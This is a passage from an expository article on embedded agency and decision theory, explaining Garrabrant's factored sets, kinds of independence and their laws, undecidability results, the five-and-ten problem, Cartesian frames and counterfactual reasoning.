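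If the two coins are the factors, X₁ and the XOR are never structurally independent, because the XOR's history contains both coins. The table assumes that the first coin can land either way:

| Pair | Second coin | Relational | Probabilistic | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | any bias | yes | yes | yes |
| X₁ and XOR | fair | yes | yes | no |
| X₁ and XOR | lands 1 with probability 0.51 | yes | no | no |
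| X₁ and XOR | always lands 1 | no | no | no |

In the last row, the XOR is always the opposite of X₁.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe using the same arithmetic to hide a message by taking the XOR of each bit with a fair random bit. Someone who sees only the result learns nothing about the message, so the two are probabilistically independent. But the result is computed from the message, so they are structurally dependent. Anyone who also has the random bits can recover the message.

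The verdict the agent should act on depends on what it is doing. If it wants to predict X₁ and is certain that the second coin is fair, it can ignore the XOR without making its prediction worse. If the second coin might be biased, or if the agent might later see it, the structural verdict is a useful warning. But that verdict doesn't measure how much information the XOR carries about X₁. With a fair first coin, the XOR carries only about 0.0003 bits when q = 0.51 and about 0.53 bits when q = 0.9, yet the structural verdict is the same in both cases.

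The example also shows that a single distribution may not determine the factors. If both coins are fair, all four worlds are equally likely, and the distribution factorizes equally well into X₁ and X₂, X₁ and the XOR, or X₂ and the XOR. If both coins are biased, it factorizes only into X₁ and X₂ among these pairs. Coincidences like the one with fair coins become a serious obstacle for agents that are unsure of logical facts.

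### Factors behind the observations

The combinations an agent observes may not divide into useful factors. For example, the company table with a missing row has five rows, and since five is prime, its only factorization has a single factor. *Factored space models*, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed from Garrabrant's earlier work, remove this restriction by factoring a set of hidden worlds instead of the observations. A model consists of this factored set and a function that assigns an observation to each world, and several worlds may produce the same observation. The model fits a distribution over observations if some factorizing distribution over the hidden worlds produces it.

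For the two tosses of a coin from the bag of bent coins, a factored space model has five factors:

- which coin the person draws;
- how the first toss would land with the heads-heavy coin, and how it would land with the tails-heavy coin;
- how the second toss would land with each coin, as two more factors.

These give 2⁵ = 32 hidden worlds, but only eight observable combinations of coin and tosses. The first toss's history consists of the choice of coin and the two factors for the first toss. The second toss's history also contains the choice of coin, so the tosses are structurally dependent. Once the agent knows that the person drew the heads-heavy coin, the first toss depends only on how that coin would land first, and the second only on how it would land second. The histories are now disjoint, so the tosses are structurally independent given the coin.

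One can convert any causal graph whose variables take finitely many values in the same way, by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that variables in the graph are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent in the resulting model. Pearl's garden has one factor for the season, four each for rain, sprinkler and wet pavement, and two for slipperiness. These 15 factors give 65,536 hidden worlds, which correspond to 64 observable ones. The agent still needs only 17 numbers to specify a factorizing distribution, the same as for the graph.

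Structural independence also applies to variables that are not points in the graph, such as the number of heads in the two tosses. The history of this number is the union of the two tosses' histories, because changing any of their five factors can change the number.

Every distribution has at least one factored space model, since the agent can treat the set of observations as a single factor. So a model is informative only if it has several factors.

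### Infinitely many factors

So far the number of worlds has been finite. Garrabrant wants to allow infinitely many, partly because infinitely many factors might make it possible to treat time as continuous. But an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with one factor for each toss, already causes two problems.

First, a variable may have no smallest generating set. An example is whether heads came up only finitely many times in an infinite sequence of tosses. Changing finitely many tosses never changes the answer, so one can remove any toss from a generating set and still have a generating set. No generating set is therefore the smallest. If one instead defines the history as the factors that all generating sets share, it is empty, and the variable counts as independent of itself even though it has two possible values.

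The second problem affects the fundamental theorem. Let X be the question "are all the tosses 0?" and Y the question "are all the tosses 1?" Both answers depend on every toss, so X and Y ought to be structurally dependent. With 100 fair tosses, they are dependent in every sense, because each answer can be yes, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but they can't both be yes at once.

With infinitely many independent tosses, all of them can be 0 with positive probability only if the probabilities of a 1 have a finite sum, and all of them can be 1 with positive probability only if the probabilities of a 0 do. These conditions can't both hold, since the two probabilities for each toss add up to one. So in every factorizing distribution, at least one of the two events has probability zero, which makes X and Y probabilistically independent even though they share every factor. For this reason, Garrabrant did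 not expect the theorem to extend to infinitely many factors, but he conjectured that it holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values.

Mayer extends the theorem to any number of factors by changing the definition of a history. The theory starts from a reference distribution that makes the factors independent. It then considers only other factorizing distributions that assign probability zero to the same events, and histories ignore those events. Under any reference distribution, "all 0" or "all 1" has probability zero, so the answer to at least one of the two questions is "no" with probability one. The variable for that question has an empty history, which makes X and Y structurally independent. Mayer's definition therefore preserves the theorem but contradicts the intuition that variables which depend on the same tosses must be structurally dependent.

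Conditioning on Z needs a further change, because each value of Z may have probability zero, as when Z is an exact temperature, for example, and the agent then can't condition on the values one by one. Mayer therefore lets the set of factors in the history depend on the value of Z, and chooses it for all values at once. Mayer also replaces the rectangle condition with the requirement that the factors in the set be probabilistically independent of the remaining factors given Z, and proves that if this holds under the reference distribution, it holds under all the others in the class.

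In the finite case, an agent that knows the factors can check structural independence without probabilities. Under Mayer's definition, the agent must first decide which events have probability zero.

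## Which laws do the three notions share, and can their consequences be computed?

Checking an independence against a full table of possibilities or probabilities can take a lot of work. An agent can avoid much of it by deriving new independences from ones it has already established. To do so, it needs laws about which independences follow from which. Relational, probabilistic and structural independence share four basic laws but differ on others. For relational and probabilistic independence, no program can determine in every case whether another independence follows from a given list.

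### The four semigraphoid laws

Write X ⊥ Y | Z for "X and Y are independent given Z", and YW for the variables Y and W taken together. A *semigraphoid* is a system of independence statements that obeys these laws:

- *Symmetry*: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y.
- *Decomposition*: if X ⊥ YW | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z. If two facts together are irrelevant, each is irrelevant alone.
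- *Weak union*: if X ⊥ YW | Z, then X ⊥ W | YZ. If two facts together are irrelevant, learning one does not make the other relevant.
- *Contraction*: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | YZ, then X ⊥ YW | Z. If one fact is irrelevant, and another is irrelevant to someone who knows the first, then both together are irrelevant.

To prove contraction for relational independence, suppose that x can occur with z, and that y and w can occur together with z.

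1. Since x and y can each occur with z, X ⊥ Y | Z implies that x, y and z can occur together.
2. So x can occur with y and z, and we already know that w can.
3. By X ⊥ W | YZ, all four values can then occur together, as X ⊥ YW | Z requires.

For probabilistic independence, contraction follows from P(x | y, w, z) = P(x | y, z) = P(x | z), which holds whenever y, w and z have positive probability together. Structural independence inherits all such laws from probabilistic independence. If a law's premises hold structurally, by the fundamental theorem they hold in every factorizing distribution. The conclusion then holds in every factorizing distribution too, so it holds structurally.

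Wilson explains why such different notions obey the same laws. Given any measure of how plausible x is given y, Y is irrelevant to X if learning Y never changes that measure. Contraction then always holds, by the same chain of equations. Decomposition and weak union also hold if the measure is *conditionally coherent*, meaning that if x is equally plausible for every value of Y, it is just as plausible before one learns Y. Probability and the bare distinction between possible and impossible both meet this condition, but upper and lower bounds on probabilities may not. Wilson found symmetry the hardest law to justify this way. It holds if the agent can combine the plausibility of x given y with that of y by an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication.

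### Intersection and composition

Two further laws separate the notions:

- *Intersection*: if X ⊥ Y | WZ and X ⊥ W | YZ, then X ⊥ YW | Z.
- *Composition*: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ YW | Z.

| Law | Relational | Probabilistic | Structural | D-separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four semigraphoid laws | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | not always | not always | not always | yes |
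| Composition | not always | not always | yes | yes |

Relational and probabilistic independence both violate composition. Given two fair coins and their XOR, the first coin is independent of the second coin and of the XOR separately, but those two together determine it. Similarly, if X is the XOR of twenty fair coins, any nineteen of them are irrelevant to X, but all twenty determine it. An agent that checks variables one at a time could therefore dismiss every coin. Structural independence satisfies composition because the history of several variables together is the union of their histories. If X has no factor in common with any of them, it has none in common with the whole group.

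Intersection fails when two variables carry the same information. Suppose two reliable witnesses report how a coin landed. Given either report, the other is irrelevant to the coin, but the two reports together are relevant. This holds under all three notions.

Textbooks usually say that intersection holds for probabilities when every combination of values has positive probability, but Wilson shows that a weaker condition is enough. For each z, the condition uses a chessboard whose rows are the values of Y and whose columns are the values of W. A square is marked if its combination can occur with z. Intersection holds if, on every such board, a rook can travel between any two marked squares while stopping only on marked squares. This is because the premises imply that x is equally plausible on all marked squares in the same row or column, and therefore on every square the rook can reach. With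 the two witnesses, only two diagonally opposite squares are marked, so the rook can't get from one to the other.

Wilson also shows how this law can mislead an agent. Let X be a visitor's shoe size, Y the visitor's height in millimetres rounded down, and W the height to the nearest millimetre. Each value of Y can occur with two neighbouring values of W, so the marked squares form a staircase that a rook can climb. Someone who knows one of the heights learns almost nothing about shoe size from the other, so an agent might accept both X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ W | Y. Intersection then implies that shoe size is independent of height, which is false because each of the rook's steps introduces a tiny error and the errors add up over hundreds of steps. An agent may be right to drop a variable that is nearly irrelevant, but it can't safely use near-independences as premises in these laws.

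### Many readings and their mean

D-separation always obeys intersection, so causal graphs can't represent some simple cases in which one variable determines another. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a set of measurements, their mean and a noisy copy of the mean.

Suppose an agent takes many temperature readings, X, and computes their mean, Y. A faulty display shows the mean with some random noise added. Call the displayed number Z. Then:

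- X ⊥ Z | Y, because the individual readings tell us nothing more about the display once we know the mean.
- Y ⊥ Z | X, because anyone who knows the readings can compute the mean, so the display adds nothing.
- Z is not independent of XY, because a higher mean makes a higher number on the display more likely.

If intersection held here, the two independences would imply that Z is independent of XY, which is false. Any graph in which both independences are d-separations must also d-separate Z from XY, so no graph has d-separations that exactly match the independences. The natural graph, readings → mean → display, gives X ⊥ Z | Y but not Y ⊥ Z | X, because an arrow joins the mean to the display.

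Structural independence handles all three statements correctly if we use one factor for each reading and one for the noise. Given the readings, the mean has an empty history, so it shares no factor with the display. Given the mean, the display depends only on the noise, and the readings depend only on their own factors. With nothing given, the display's history includes the readings' factors, so it overlaps with the readings' histories.

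An embedded agent needs to reason about such variables because it can't store every detail, so it has to work with summaries. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a gas, whose temperature is a function of the kinetic energies of its particles. An agent can track the temperature and ignore the particles if, given the temperature, they are irrelevant to everything the agent cares about. To express that irrelevance as an independence, the agent needs a model that includes both the particles and the temperature.

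### Graphical reasoning without probabilities

When a graph does fit, the four semigraphoid laws are enough to justify reading independences off it. Suppose a rumour passes along the chain A → B → C → D, and let each letter stand for the version that person tells. Each person hears the rumour only from the one before, so C ⊥ A | B and D ⊥ AB | C. In the graph, B blocks the only path from A to D, so d-separation gives A ⊥ D | B. We can derive the same result from the laws:

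1. Weak union turns D ⊥ AB | C into D ⊥ A | BC.
2. Symmetry gives A ⊥ D | BC and A ⊥ C | B.
3. Contraction combines these into A ⊥ CD | B.
4. Decomposition gives A ⊥ D | B.

None of these steps uses probabilities. An agent that knows only which versions each person might pass on can conclude that, given B's version, learning A's version does not rule out any version that D might tell.

Thomas Verma, who worked with Pearl, proved that this works in any semigraphoid. The variables can be put in any order. Each variable then receives arrows from a set of earlier variables, chosen so that, given that set, it is independent of the other earlier ones. Every d-separation in the resulting graph is an independence that holds in the semigraphoid.

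In *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, Fritz and Klingler (2022) draw a causal model as a circuit, with a box for each mechanism and a wire for each variable. A box can contain probabilities or just list the possible outputs for each input. To test whether Z separates X from Y, one deletes the mechanisms that affect none of these variables, cuts the wires for Z, and checks whether X and Y are still connected. Fritz and Klingler use category theory to prove that a distribution fits the circuit exactly when it has every independence that this test predicts. Their theorem also covers sets of possibilities, so an agent can test a causal model against a table of possible rows. The proof assumes that any process with several outputs can produce them one at a time, each depending on the inputs and the earlier outputs. The test does not work in general if the model contains hidden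 variables.

### Prices, ranks and orderings

Hannula's equation for independence, R(x, y, z) · R(z) = R(x, z) · R(y, z), also applies to numbers that are not probabilities. The hotel table from earlier could not be split when price was treated as a column. Hannula instead attaches the price to each combination of room, date and guests, replaces multiplication in the equation with addition, and takes the lowest price over any variables left out.

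For a double room for two on 20 August, the equation becomes 140 + 100 = 120 + 120. The price of that room is 140, and the lowest price of any double is 100. The lowest price of a double on that date is 120, as is the lowest price of a double for two. The equation also holds for the other rows, so date and number of guests are independent given the room. This means that a second guest adds 20 to the price of a double and 10 to the price of a twin, whatever the date.

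Hannula proves that the semigraphoid laws hold in any number system that meets two conditions. Nonzero numbers must never add or multiply to zero, and a common nonzero factor must always cancel from both sides of an equation.

*Ranking functions* use the same arithmetic as the hotel prices. A rank measures how surprising a world is, with 0 for worlds that are not surprising. Two parts of the world are independent if the rank of any combination of their states is the sum of the ranks of those states. *Categorical Independence in Nonmonotonic and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ferguson, Haldimann and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of independence and probabilistic independence are both instances of the independent product, a construction from category theory.

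They also considered agents that order worlds from more to less typical without giving them numbers, and proved that no independent product matches the established definition of independence for such orderings. An example suggests why an ordering contains too little information. Suppose a late bus and a burnt breakfast would each be surprising. Separate orderings of the bus and breakfast outcomes do not settle whether a late bus after a good breakfast is more surprising than a punctual bus after a burnt one. An agent with ranks can settle this by adding the ranks in each case.

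### A law that holds for probabilities but not for possibilities

In the 1980s, Pearl and Paz conjectured that a finite set of laws would yield every valid inference from some conditional independences to others. Milan Studený refuted this conjecture, as Kühne and Yashfe (2022) recount in a short history of the problem in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*.

Studený first found a law that holds for all probability distributions but does not follow from the semigraphoid laws. It says that if

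A ⊥ B, C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B and A ⊥ B | CD,

then

C ⊥ D, A ⊥ B | C, A ⊥ B | D and C ⊥ D | AB.

The proof uses mutual information, written I, which is never negative and is zero exactly when two variables are independent. The following equation holds for any four variables:

I(A; B) + I(C; D | A) + I(C; D | B) + I(A; B | CD) = I(C; D) + I(A; B | C) + I(A; B | D) + I(C; D | AB).

To check it, write each term using entropy, H, which measures the uncertainty about a group of variables. For example, I(C; D | A) = H(AC) + H(AD) − H(A) − H(ACD). After cancelling, both sides equal H(AC) + H(AD) + H(BC) + H(BD) − H(AB) − H(CD) − H(ABCD). If the four premises hold, the left side is zero, so the right side is too. No mutual information term on the right can be negative, so each must be zero, which proves the four conclusions.

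Studený's law fails for relational independence. Suppose that at most one of two suspects, Carl and Dana, is guilty. Two truthful witnesses, Ann and Bob, each name one suspect who is innocent. There are six possibilities:

| Ann clears | Bob clears | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | Carl | innocent | innocent |
| Carl | Dana | innocent | innocent |
| Dana | Carl | innocent | innocent |
| Dana | Dana | innocent | innocent |
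| Carl | Carl | innocent | guilty |
| Dana | Dana | guilty | innocent |

Let A and B be the witnesses' answers, and let C and D be whether Carl and Dana are guilty. All four premises hold relationally:

- Every pair of answers can occur, so A ⊥ B.
- Either witness's answer settles whether one of the suspects is guilty, which leaves nothing to learn about that suspect from the other. So C ⊥ D | A and C ⊥ D | B.
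- If both suspects are innocent, every pair of answers can occur, and if one is guilty, only one pair can. So A ⊥ B | CD.

But C ⊥ D is false, because either suspect could be guilty but not both.

No distribution whose support is exactly the six rows in this example satisfies all four premises. If one did, Studený's law would make C and D probabilistically independent, and therefore relationally independent, which they are not. So although any single relational independence in a table is also probabilistic under some distribution with the same support, an agent that finds several can't assume that one such distribution makes them all probabilistic.

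Structural independence obeys Studený's law because it inherits all such laws from probabilistic independence. Studený also compared several kinds of independence and found other laws that hold for some kinds but not for others. Li (2022) points out in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* that some inferences are valid only for probabilities and others only for database tables.

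The list is still incomplete after adding Studený's law to the other four. In 1992, Studený proved that no finite list of laws gives all the valid inferences for probabilistic independence. Database researchers had already proved the same for relational independence, which they studied as embedded multivalued dependencies.

### Decidable and undecidable cases

Even without a finite list of laws, a program that decides which statements follow from others may still exist. One does exist for statements that mention every variable, as Fagin's multivalued dependencies do. The semigraphoid laws are complete for these statements, and the program can run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Hannula shows that the valid inferences among these statements are the same for relational and probabilistic independence.

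Hannula's theorem also provides a simple way to find counterexamples, because any invalid inference between statements of this kind fails in some table with two rows. In a two-row table, X ⊥ Y | Z fails exactly when the rows agree on Z but differ on both X and Y, because swapping their X values then gives a row that is not in the table.

The problem is much harder for statements that leave some variables out. In 1995, Christian Herrmann proved that inference between embedded multivalued dependencies is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly. His proof did not cover probabilistic independence, which has different valid inferences. Geiger and Pearl had asked about the probabilistic case in 1993, and it stayed open until 2022, when Li, and independently Kühne and Yashfe, proved that it is also undecidable.

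Li's proof uses independence statements to describe algebra. Its basic pattern has three variables, where each pair is independent and any two determine the third, as with two fair coins and their XOR. This pattern forces all possible values of the three variables to have equal probability.

1. X and Y are independent and z adds nothing to them, so P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y).
2. X and Z are also independent, and x and z determine y, so P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(z).
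3. Therefore P(y) = P(z), and the same argument for other pairs makes all the probabilities equal.

Li then links seven variables by several of these patterns, so that their values behave like elements of a finite group under addition. Additional independence statements can encode equations in a finite algebraic system. Whether another independence statement follows from these depends on whether the equations force two expressions to be equal. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always decide whether equations do so.

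An agent can still discover that an independence does not follow by searching larger and larger distributions for a counterexample. If the independence does follow, the search never ends, and the agent has no general way to know that it should stop.

These proofs do not carry over to structural independence, because composition rules out the basic pattern, in which X is independent of Y and of Z but determined by the two together. By composition, if X is structurally independent of both Y and Z, it is structurally independent of YZ. Since YZ determines X, X then has an empty history and can take only one value.

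Garrabrant posed a related question about factored sets in 2021. Given a list of structural independences and dependences among the variables an agent observes, can a program always decide whether the list implies that one variable's history lies inside another's? If there were a known limit on how large the factored sets need to be, a program could check every one up to that size, but Garrabrant did not have one. The question still appears to be open.

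### What a small agent can compute

An agent could avoid undecidability by limiting how many values each variable can take. With n yes-or-no variables, it can treat the 2ⁿ probabilities in the full table as unknowns and write each independence as polynomial equations between them. Algorithms exist for deciding whether such equations have a solution, so the implication problem becomes decidable. But Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, proves that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds even when every variable has only two values, a case that other researchers had conjectured might be easier.

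The agent could instead restrict the kinds of statement it uses. *Implication Problems over Positive Semirings* (Hirvonen, 2025) compares many such restrictions. For probabilities, inference takes polynomial time if the agent uses only unconditional independences and statements that two individual variables have the same distribution. If it combines unconditional independences with statements that some variables determine others, inference is undecidable again. The basic pattern in Li's proof uses only these two kinds of statement.

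A causal graph is another way to keep inference manageable. The time needed to check a d-separation grows in proportion to the number of arrows. But this advantage disappears if the agent has to combine two graphs, perhaps because it learned one from another agent. Li (2024) proves in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no program can always decide whether an independence follows from two graphs together.

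Some cases are still easy. Suppose one graph is the rumour chain A → B → C → D, and another implies AB ⊥ C. The chain gives AB ⊥ D | C, so by contraction AB ⊥ CD, which neither graph implies alone. But Li also shows how to construct two graphs for which the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a particular independence follows.

The difficulty arises only if the agent takes both graphs to be correct. If it knows only that at least one is correct, an independence is guaranteed exactly when both graphs imply it, so checking d-separation in each graph is enough.

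An agent that trusts both graphs can apply the semigraphoid laws to all their independences. It will never derive a false independence, but it may miss some true ones. When it misses one, it wastes effort on variables it could have ignored, but its predictions are no worse.

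## How can an agent describe its own observations and choices?

An agent needs variables to apply these laws to. Two that matter for any decision are what the agent has seen and what it will do. Probabilities work poorly for describing the agent's action when the agent can predict it.

### Five dollars or ten

If Emmy is certain that she will take the ten-dollar bill and not the five, her probability of getting $5 given that she takes the five is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. She therefore can't conclude that taking the five is worse, although that is her reason for not taking it.

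An agent that uses logic instead of probability may take a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let B be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

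1. Suppose B has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of B is true. The second half is true too, because the agent does not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. So if B has a proof, B is true. The agent can prove this by reasoning about its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if B has a proof, then B is true" can also prove B. So B has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

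More thinking time does not correct this mistake, because the proof is valid.

Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help either. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is then positive, so the agent can divide by it. But if the agent goes right, its circuits are damaged, so it expects going right to be disastrous. This may be its only reason for going left.

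One could also force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn the consequences of an action when nobody expects it, which may differ from the consequences of doing it habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's security guard example, a single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire a habitual thief.

### Probabilities for events that will not happen

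Probability theory can avoid the division by zero by using a *full conditional measure*, which takes conditional probability as the basic notion. It gives a value to P(A | B) for every event B that contains at least one world, even if B has probability zero. The usual rules still apply, such as P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) · P(B | C) whenever B and C can occur together.

With finitely many worlds, we can picture such a measure as a ranked list of distributions that cover different worlds. To condition on an event, the agent uses the first distribution that gives the event a positive probability. Emmy's first distribution gives probability 1 to the world where she takes the ten and gets $10, and her second gives probability 1 to the world where she takes the five and gets $5. So P(gets $5 | takes five) = 1 even though P(takes five) = 0, and she can see that the ten is better. Such a list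 is a simple kind of lexicographic probability, which Cozman studies alongside full conditional measures in *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities*.

The rules don't specify what Emmy should put in the second distribution. She could include a world where taking the five also brings a million-dollar bonus or a beating, and if she never takes the five, she will never find out that she was wrong. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* instead gives the agent an idealized oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities, even for actions the agent never takes. The agent then picks the action with the higher chance of winning.

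Cozman and Seidenfeld, in *Independence for full conditional measures, graphoids and bayesian networks*, compare several definitions of independence for full conditional measures and show that the laws of weak union, contraction and intersection may fail when some events have probability zero.

Weak union can fail if we define X and Y as independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for every z that can occur, including those with probability zero. Suppose Emmy is certain to take the ten and two fair coins land independently, but in her second distribution, where she takes the five, the coins always match.

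- The first coin is independent of the pair made up of her action and the second coin. If she takes the ten, each result of the two tosses has probability 1/4 = 1/2 · 1/2. If she takes the five, both sides of the equation are zero.
- By weak union, the coins should then be independent given her action. But given that she takes the five, two heads have probability 1/2, not 1/4.

Under the textbook definition, independence given an impossible action holds trivially, so weak union still holds. Here the agent can ask what would happen if it took the five, but it can no longer use weak union to work out what to ignore in that case. The derivation of d-separation for the rumour chain used both weak union and contraction, so the agent can no longer safely read independences off a graph either. Cozman and Seidenfeld propose a notion called "full" independence and suggest how to build a theory of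 Bayesian networks that allows for events of probability zero.

### A row for every option

Another approach starts from the agent's options and uses no probabilities. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a *Cartesian frame* as a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair. Drawn as a table, it has a row for each option and a column for each state. Emmy's frame has two rows, "take the five" and "take the ten", and a single column, with the entries $5 and $10. She can compare the two options even if she knows which she will choose.

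In slides of the same name, Garrabrant (2020) gives the example of an agent that sees the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry it | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| never carry it | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| carry it only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| carry it only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

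An agent in a Cartesian frame *observes* an event if it can make any choice depend on whether the event happens. For any two options, it must have an option that gives the same world as the first when the event happens and the same world as the second when it doesn't. This agent observes rain. For example, "carry it only in rain" gives the same world as "always carry it" when it rains and the same world as "never carry it" when it doesn't. An agent that can't see the weather has only the first two rows, so it does not observe rain.

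An agent *controls* an event if one of its options guarantees the event and another prevents it, whatever the environment does. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same event, as long as the environment has at least one state. An agent that did both would have an option that copies the preventing option when the event happens and the guaranteeing option when it doesn't. Under that option, the event would happen if and only if it didn't happen, which is a contradiction.

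Cartesian frames avoid the division by zero by taking free choice as a starting assumption. Emmy's frame gives the right answer for taking the five because whoever drew it up wrote $5 in that row. This leaves unexplained how an agent that can prove which row it will choose could work out what to write in the other rows.

### Observing the weather

Garrabrant later used factored sets to describe observation. A Cartesian frame is in effect a model with two factors, the agent's option and the environment's state. With more factors, we can split the agent's option into parts.

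The eight cells of the umbrella table can serve as eight worlds, with three factors:

- the weather;
- what the agent would do in rain;
- what the agent would do in sun.

Rohin Shah, summarizing Garrabrant's theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, divides rain and a wet sidewalk into three factors in the same way.

Let A be a choice, E an event, and W a variable that records everything the agent cares about. By Garrabrant's definition, A observes E with respect to W if

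1. A is structurally independent of whether E happens; and
2. given that E does not happen, A is structurally independent of W.

Variables are structurally independent when their histories, the sets of factors that fix each variable, do not overlap. If both conditions hold, the agent can safely assume E when it makes the choice, because the choice can't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about.

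Suppose the agent cares about the weather and whether it is carrying an umbrella. Let A be what the agent would do if it rained, and let E be the event that it rains.

1. A's history is {choice for rain}, and the history of whether it rains is {weather}. They do not overlap.
2. Given sun, four worlds remain, one for each combination of the two choices, so the factors stay separate. Whether the agent has an umbrella then depends only on its choice for sun. W's history is {choice for sun}, which does not overlap with A's.

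The choice for rain therefore observes rain, and likewise the choice for sun observes sun. Garrabrant says that an agent observes a *variable* if its whole choice is structurally independent of that variable and splits into parts, one for each value, such that each part is irrelevant to W when its value does not occur. So this agent observes the weather. The split is necessary because the whole choice does not observe rain. It includes the choice for sun, so it is still relevant to W on sunny days.

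An agent that can't see the weather has only two factors, the weather and whether it carries an umbrella. Given sun, its choice still determines whether it carries an umbrella, so the second condition fails.

None of this depends on how likely the agent is to carry an umbrella. An agent that is certain it would carry one in rain can still consider not carrying one, as long as its set includes worlds where it rains and the agent has no umbrella. It must therefore keep those worlds even if it can prove they will not happen.

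The verdict depends on what the agent cares about. Suppose an employer can read the agent's source code and pays a bonus on sunny days to agents that would carry an umbrella in rain. What the agent would do in rain then affects its income on sunny days, so the second condition fails, even though the agent sees the weather as clearly as before.

### Seeing without observing

Two thought experiments each violate one of the conditions. The first is the philosopher Gary Drescher's transparent version of *Newcomb's problem*. An agent sees two open boxes, a small one holding $1,000 and a large one, and may take both or only the large one. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the agent finds the large box full.

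The factors are what the agent would do if it saw the large box full and what it would do if it saw it empty. The choice for a full box determines whether the box is full, so the two histories overlap and the first condition fails. The second condition holds because, if the box is empty, the agent must be one that would have taken both boxes on seeing it full. The choice for a full box is then already settled and has an empty history.

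An agent that treats the full box as given might take both boxes for the extra $1,000, but an agent that would do this never finds the box full.

In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov proposed, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent sees tails and has to decide whether to pay.

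The factors are the coin and whether the agent would pay. They are separate, so the first condition holds. But given heads, the agent's willingness to pay determines whether it gets $10,000, so the second condition fails. An agent that assumes tails will refuse, since paying then only costs it $100. Before the toss, however, an agent that pays expects to gain ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950 on average, and one that refuses expects to gain nothing.

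Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that needs only an opponent who is good at reasoning about people. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she would always show a low card, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents. What Alice would do with a low card affects what she loses when the card is high, so even while she is looking at a low card, she can't safely assume that it is low.

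*Updateless decision theory* handles both thought experiments by having the agent act as its earlier self would have wanted. That earlier self has to compare complete plans for responding to every situation the agent might face, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic embedded agent can't foresee all those situations. If Garrabrant's two conditions hold, the agent can skip this comparison and ignore every world in which the event did not happen.

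### When a "what if" has one answer

To ask what would have happened if a variable had been different, one can change the factors in its history and leave the other factors alone. This change is unambiguous only if the variable's value determines the value of every factor in its history. Garrabrant calls such a variable *counterfactable*.

When two coins are tossed, how the first one lands is counterfactable, but whether they match is not. If they landed heads and tails, there are two ways they could have matched: both heads or both tails.

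The same ambiguity affects an agent's actions. Suppose it is raining and the agent has no umbrella, but it would have carried one if it were sunny. "What if it had been carrying an umbrella?" could mean that its choice for rain was different or that the weather was sunny. "What if it had chosen to carry an umbrella in rain?" has only one answer, because the choice for rain is a factor.

An ambiguous counterfactual question can still have a clear answer if we care about only some of the consequences. A variable X is *counterfactable relative to W* if, given X, the factors in X's history are structurally independent of W. For example, suppose a player wins a prize whenever two coins match, and let X be whether they match. If W is whether the player wins, then "you would have won if the coins had matched" is true regardless of how they came to match. But if W is the result of the second coin,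 it is still ambiguous what W would have been if the coins had matched.

This helps explain why people find the choice between five and ten dollars easy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who, asked what would happen if they took the five, thinks "I'd have to be blind!" Suppose the person would take the five only if they were blind or in a contrary mood. The question leaves open which would be true, so it is unclear what they would be able to see. But they would have five dollars either way, which is all they need to know to make the choice.

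A counterfactual can also be well defined but useless. Suppose the agent goes right if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and left otherwise. Then "what if it went right?" has a single answer, in which the agent's circuits are damaged. To learn whether the right-hand path is good, the agent needs a model in which its choice of path is separate from the state of its circuits.

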